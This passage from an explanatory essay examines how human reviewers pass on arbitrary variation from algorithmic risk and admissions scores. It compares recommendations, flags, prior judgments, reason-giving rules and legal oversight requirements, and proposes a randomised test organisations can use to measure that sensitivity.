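Participants responded more strongly to recommendations than to flags. If a clinician would otherwise call the police in half of cases, the published odds ratios imply that a recommendation to call them would raise that to about 73%, and a flag from the same model would raise it to about 61%. Adam and colleagues also trained a model to suggest the police more often for Black and Muslim men. When it made recommendations, both clinicians and non-experts called the police more often for those men than for others. When it only raised flags, neither group called the police more often for those men, and the flags had no detectable effect on how often participants called the police. Clinical experience did not significantly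 reduce the harm from biased recommendations.

The experiment was about bias, but it bears on arbitrary variation because it measured how far decisions moved with the model's output. If a message moves decisions less, reviewers will also pass on less of the model's arbitrariness. The evidence for a gap between recommendations and flags is strong among non-experts and for the biased model. For clinicians using the unbiased model, the published intervals imply that the gap could be due to chance (p of about 0.07).

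Flags also weaken the effect of good advice. Non-experts showed no clear response to flags even from the unbiased model, so an organisation whose reviewers need help could lose much of the benefit of the model. *Owning Decisions*, a philosophical analysis of decision support, argues that a descriptive system leaves the choice of action to a person but can still favour certain goals. For example, the hotline flagged the risk that the man would be violent, but it could have flagged the risk that the police would hurt him. Albright studied the opposite change in Kentucky, where judges granted lenient bail more often after the state added a recommendation to a score it already used.

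Coarse bands hide small differences between models but enlarge any difference that crosses a boundary. Suppose the university replaces its 100-point scale with four 25-point bands, and a retrained model scores everyone 10 points higher. Among applicants below the top band, 60% stay in their band and 40% move up one band. The average change is still 10 points, because 40% of 25 is 10. A novice who treats each band as its midpoint and gives it a weight of 0.8 would therefore change about 8% of her decisions, as she would with the original scale. With bands, though, she would change decisions only for applicants who crossed a boundary.

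If she allows for the coarseness of the bands, she gives them a weight of about 0.72 instead. That cuts the changed decisions to about 7%, but it raises the error variance of her assessments from 80 to 110. In this example, bands mostly move arbitrariness from one group of applicants to another. They help more where reviewers would otherwise rank people by exact score, because a one-point difference can then decide who gets the last place.

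### Showing that models disagree

An organisation with two good models could show the reviewer both scores. She would see the same screen whichever model the organisation preferred, so that preference could not affect her decision. If the scores differed, the outcome would depend on how she handled the difference.

*Dissenting Explanations* (Reingold, Shen and Talati, 2023) used models of similar performance, which brings it closer to predictive multiplicity than most studies. Participants tried to identify deceptive reviews. Showing them a conflicting prediction and an explanation for it reduced their overreliance on the model without lowering their overall accuracy.

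Other experiments are less encouraging. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people received advice from panels of AI systems. A single dissenting system partly relieved the pressure to conform but did not necessarily make decisions more accurate. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants saw the separate assessments behind a piece of AI advice, including one based on an image. They followed the advice more often when the assessments agreed. Revealing a disagreement had no effect on their decisions, although disagreement was a useful sign that the advice might be wrong.

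Models trained on the same records often agree because they make the same mistakes, so showing reviewers that the models agree can make them more confident in a shared error. If reviewers ignore disagreement, showing it to them doesn't help the people whose scores are arbitrary.

Explanations can increase reviewers' deference to models. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites research in which people could become more reliant on a system when a notice of disagreement also included what had driven each model's prediction. Adam and colleagues cite other studies in which making a model easier to interpret sometimes made people worse at detecting its mistakes. An explanation can also show a reviewer why a model produced a score without showing why her employer chose that model over an equally good one. Both models can have sensible explanations, as the Catalan prison models might, since they gave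 widely different weights to the same facts.

### Judging the case before seeing the score

A reviewer who records her own view before seeing the score can compare the two. In Noti and Chen's *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), 1,096 Mechanical Turk workers estimated the risk that each of 50 defendants would violate the terms of their release. One group always saw the algorithm's estimate after making their own, and could then revise theirs. On average, they moved about a third of the way towards the algorithm's estimate (an influence of 0.32).

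In Green and Chen's *Disparate Interactions*, where participants did not record an estimate before seeing the score, influence was 0.61. The comparison is rough, because Green and Chen compared different people, while Noti and Chen compared each person's estimates before and after advice. If the comparison holds, recording a judgment first roughly halves the effect of an arbitrary difference between two models. It need not reduce accuracy, since people in an earlier experiment that Noti and Chen cite predicted most accurately when they judged first and then saw the score. In Noti and Chen's experiment, the group that did this scored 0.770 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.719 for people without advice and 0.802 for the algorithm alone.

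The protection may wear off, though. People who saw the algorithm's estimate every time began to imitate it in their first estimates. The algorithm never predicted a risk of zero, and they almost stopped predicting zero too, although participants without advice did so in 10.5% of cases and were unusually accurate when they did. After months with the same tool, a reviewer's first estimate may already be heavily influenced by the model.

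Noti and Chen mainly tested giving advice only when it was likely to help. They trained a second algorithm on 6,250 earlier human predictions to predict whether the person's first estimate or the risk score was more accurate. In the new experiment, this algorithm showed the score in 37% of cases and was right to show or withhold it 74% of the time. Participants given this selective advice scored 0.781, significantly better than those who always saw the risk score. They also predicted zero risk about as often as people without advice.

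When participants did receive advice, its influence was 0.81. In a comparison group that received advice at random, people who happened to get less of it also followed it more closely, which Noti and Chen call a scarcity effect. Multiplying 0.81 by 37% gives 0.30, almost the same as the 0.32 for people who always saw the score. The comparison is rough because the two sets of cases differ, but it suggests that selective advice improved accuracy without much reducing the score's total effect. That effect was instead concentrated on about a third of the defendants, and a different model could have selected a different third.

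### Making reviewers agree with one another

Advice can also reduce reviewer inconsistency. Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *(De)Noise*, asked 643 people to estimate the prices of 30 New York apartments and then review their answers. They measured inconsistency as the gap between each person's estimate and the group's average. The gap barely changed when participants reviewed their estimates one by one without help. When they also saw a model's price for each apartment, the gap shrank by about $122,000, and their estimates came about $105,000 closer to the real prices.

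However, everyone in that group saw advice from the same model, so they agreed partly because they had all moved towards it. A second model with equally good but different prices could have moved the whole group. Such agreement may be an improvement for an employer, because an applicant's result no longer depends on which member of staff reads the file. But it doesn't help an applicant who scores badly under the employer's model and would have scored well under another.

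Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also tested a method in which an algorithm picked out pairs of apartments that a participant had ranked differently from how most people would. The participant then reviewed each pair again, without seeing a predicted price. This reduced inconsistency by about $26,000 and error by about $33,000. Telling participants that they disagreed with the majority made no significant difference. The method needs no record of correct answers, so a university could use it for admissions. But the pairs took longer to review than single apartments, and a majority of admissions readers can share a bias.

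A second reviewer might help too, depending on when the two people see the score. Suppose two novices each combine the university's score with their own reading, and the university averages their assessments. A 10-point change in the score still moves the result by 8 points, because it affects both assessments. If the novices pool their readings before either sees the score, the combined reading is more accurate and deserves more weight, so the same change moves the result by 6.7 points. For two experts, pooling first reduces the effect from 2 points to about 1.1. The Maryland parole boards had the further advantage, as second reviewers, of information that the judges lacked.

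All these features take time, and a heavy caseload can make them ineffective. A reviewer with a few minutes per file may enter a quick guess as her first judgment and then adopt the score. Feedback on past decisions could teach reviewers how much weight to give their own judgment, but many organisations cannot tell which decisions were right. If the score is the only feedback, reviewers may just learn to predict it. In Noti and Chen's study, participants' first estimates moved closer to the algorithm's but hardly became better at predicting what defendants did.

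### Justifying departures or justifying every decision

Polish job centre clerks had to give reasons only when they rejected the computer's category, and many organisations have similar rules. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, a rule like this adds a burden to every override. In the earlier example, that burden led the judge to follow the recommendation for any defendant whose risk she put between 25% and 75%.

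If she must give reasons for every decision, the effort is the same whether or not she follows the recommendation. It therefore no longer affects her choice, and both thresholds return to 50%. If the recommendation tells her nothing new, reversing it no longer reverses any of her decisions. The employer could get the same result by requiring no reasons at all, but having to explain every decision may also make her read more carefully. Skitka and colleagues' flight simulation offers some support for this: students who had to answer for their overall performance or accuracy made fewer automation errors. The study did not compare the two kinds of duty to give reasons.

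Even when reviewers must give reasons for every decision, agreeing with the tool can easily remain less work than disagreeing. If "the score was low" counts as a sufficient reason, a reviewer can agree in one short sentence but needs a paragraph to disagree. An organisation could require reasons that refer only to the file, although a reviewer can always find something in a file to support a conclusion she has already reached. Writing reasons for every case also leaves less time for reading, which matters most where reviewers are already short of time.

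Staff may also work around a burdensome rule. Lee and colleagues cite research by Brayne and Christin in a police department and a criminal court, where algorithmic tools tended to push discretion into less visible parts of the organisation. The Polish clerks who chose interview answers to produce the category they wanted did much the same.

### What the law requires of a reviewer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include many used in admissions, hiring and credit scoring. Its requirements for these uses will now apply from December 2027. Providers must design a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions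 for policing and border control.

The EU Court of Justice's SCHUFA ruling of December 2023 concerns an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only produced scores and that banks made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Under the ruling, the legal position depends on how far the outcome follows the score, which is similar to what algorithmic sensitivity measures. The ruling does not list a reviewer's duties.

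California's privacy regulations are more specific. Businesses must meet their requirements for automated decisions from January 2027, and a person counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, the test is whether there was "meaningful human involvement", and anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. Under the Information Commissioner's Office's guidance on AI, which predates the Act, reviewers should also consider all the available data, weigh up the recommendation and have the competence to go against it.

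| Requirement | Where it appears | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness of automation bias | AI Act | Flawed advice still lowered the scores of doctors who had trained in evaluating AI |
| Authority to change the outcome | AI Act, California, UK guidance | People who could adjust recommendations intervened least when these were least accurate |
| Analysis of other relevant information | California, UK guidance | Participants with more time were more likely to depart from wrong predictions |
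| Confirmation by two people | AI Act, biometric identification only | Maryland parole boards absorbed some errors, using new information |
| Limited reliance on the score | SCHUFA ruling, UK Act | The admissions lottery measured reliance directly |

These rules largely omit the features with the best experimental support. They don't require reviewers to record their own view before seeing the score, organisations to replace recommendations with descriptive flags, or anyone to check whether an equally good model would have led to a different decision. An organisation could comply by giving capable reviewers authority and information, and still not know how much arbitrariness they pass on.

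### Can a reviewer make a bad tool look acceptable?

Ben Green, who co-wrote *Disparate Interactions*, thinks that rules of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people cannot reliably perform the oversight these policies require, and that the policies legitimise flawed tools. An agency can answer criticism of its algorithm by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and blame that official when something goes wrong. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting a tool.

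One argument for keeping the human review requirement is that reviewers sometimes do correct algorithms. Lee and colleagues cite a study of the Allegheny County hotline by Cheng and colleagues, in which workers' decisions narrowed the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children to 9%, from 20% under the algorithm alone. Another is that if the requirement were abolished, an agency might drop the reviewer but keep the algorithm, and every arbitrary difference in the recommendation would then reach the outcome.

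Neither reply defends a rule that assumes the reviewer has an effect. Green's argument applies most strongly in California and the UK, where involving a person can take a system outside the rules on automated decisions, so an organisation has a reason to employ a reviewer whether or not she changes anything. It applies less to the AI Act, where oversight adds to separate duties on accuracy, data and risk management. But the Act doesn't require providers to show that oversight is effective against multiplicity, and Green's demand for evidence is reasonable in all three jurisdictions.

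### A test that an organisation can run

An organisation can get much of that evidence from its own cases by copying the admissions lottery. It needs two models it would be willing to use, ideally trained on random subsets of the same records so that any disagreement comes from chance. It then randomly chooses which model's score reviewers see and measures the difference in outcomes. No score should trigger an outcome automatically during the test, because the random choice of model could then decide a case without any review.

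If p is the usual share of favourable decisions, the number of cases with two different scores needed for an 80% chance of detecting a given sensitivity is roughly

31 × p(1 − p) / AS².

If half of decisions are favourable, detecting a sensitivity of 5 percentage points takes about 3,100 cases on which the models disagree. A large lender could collect them quickly. A prison service whose models disagreed about 9% of people, as the Catalan models did, would need about 35,000 assessments. It might have to settle for detecting larger effects or pool its data with other services.

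The organisation should decide beforehand how much sensitivity it will tolerate and treat the result as reassuring only if the whole confidence interval lies below that limit. A limit of 1 percentage point might be strict for a lender that approves half of its applicants but lax for a university that admits 4%.

Two additions would make a low figure easier to interpret. Withholding the score in some cases would help show whether reviewers use it at all. Having two reviewers independently assess a sample of files would show whether their inconsistency had replaced the model's arbitrariness.

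The same lottery can test the design features. An organisation could ask half its reviewers to record a judgment before seeing the score, then compare algorithmic sensitivity between the two halves. It should assign the feature by reviewer, not by case, because a habit learned on one file carries over to the next. Detecting a difference of 5 points between the halves takes about four times as many cases as detecting a sensitivity of 5 points, and even more if reviewers vary widely.
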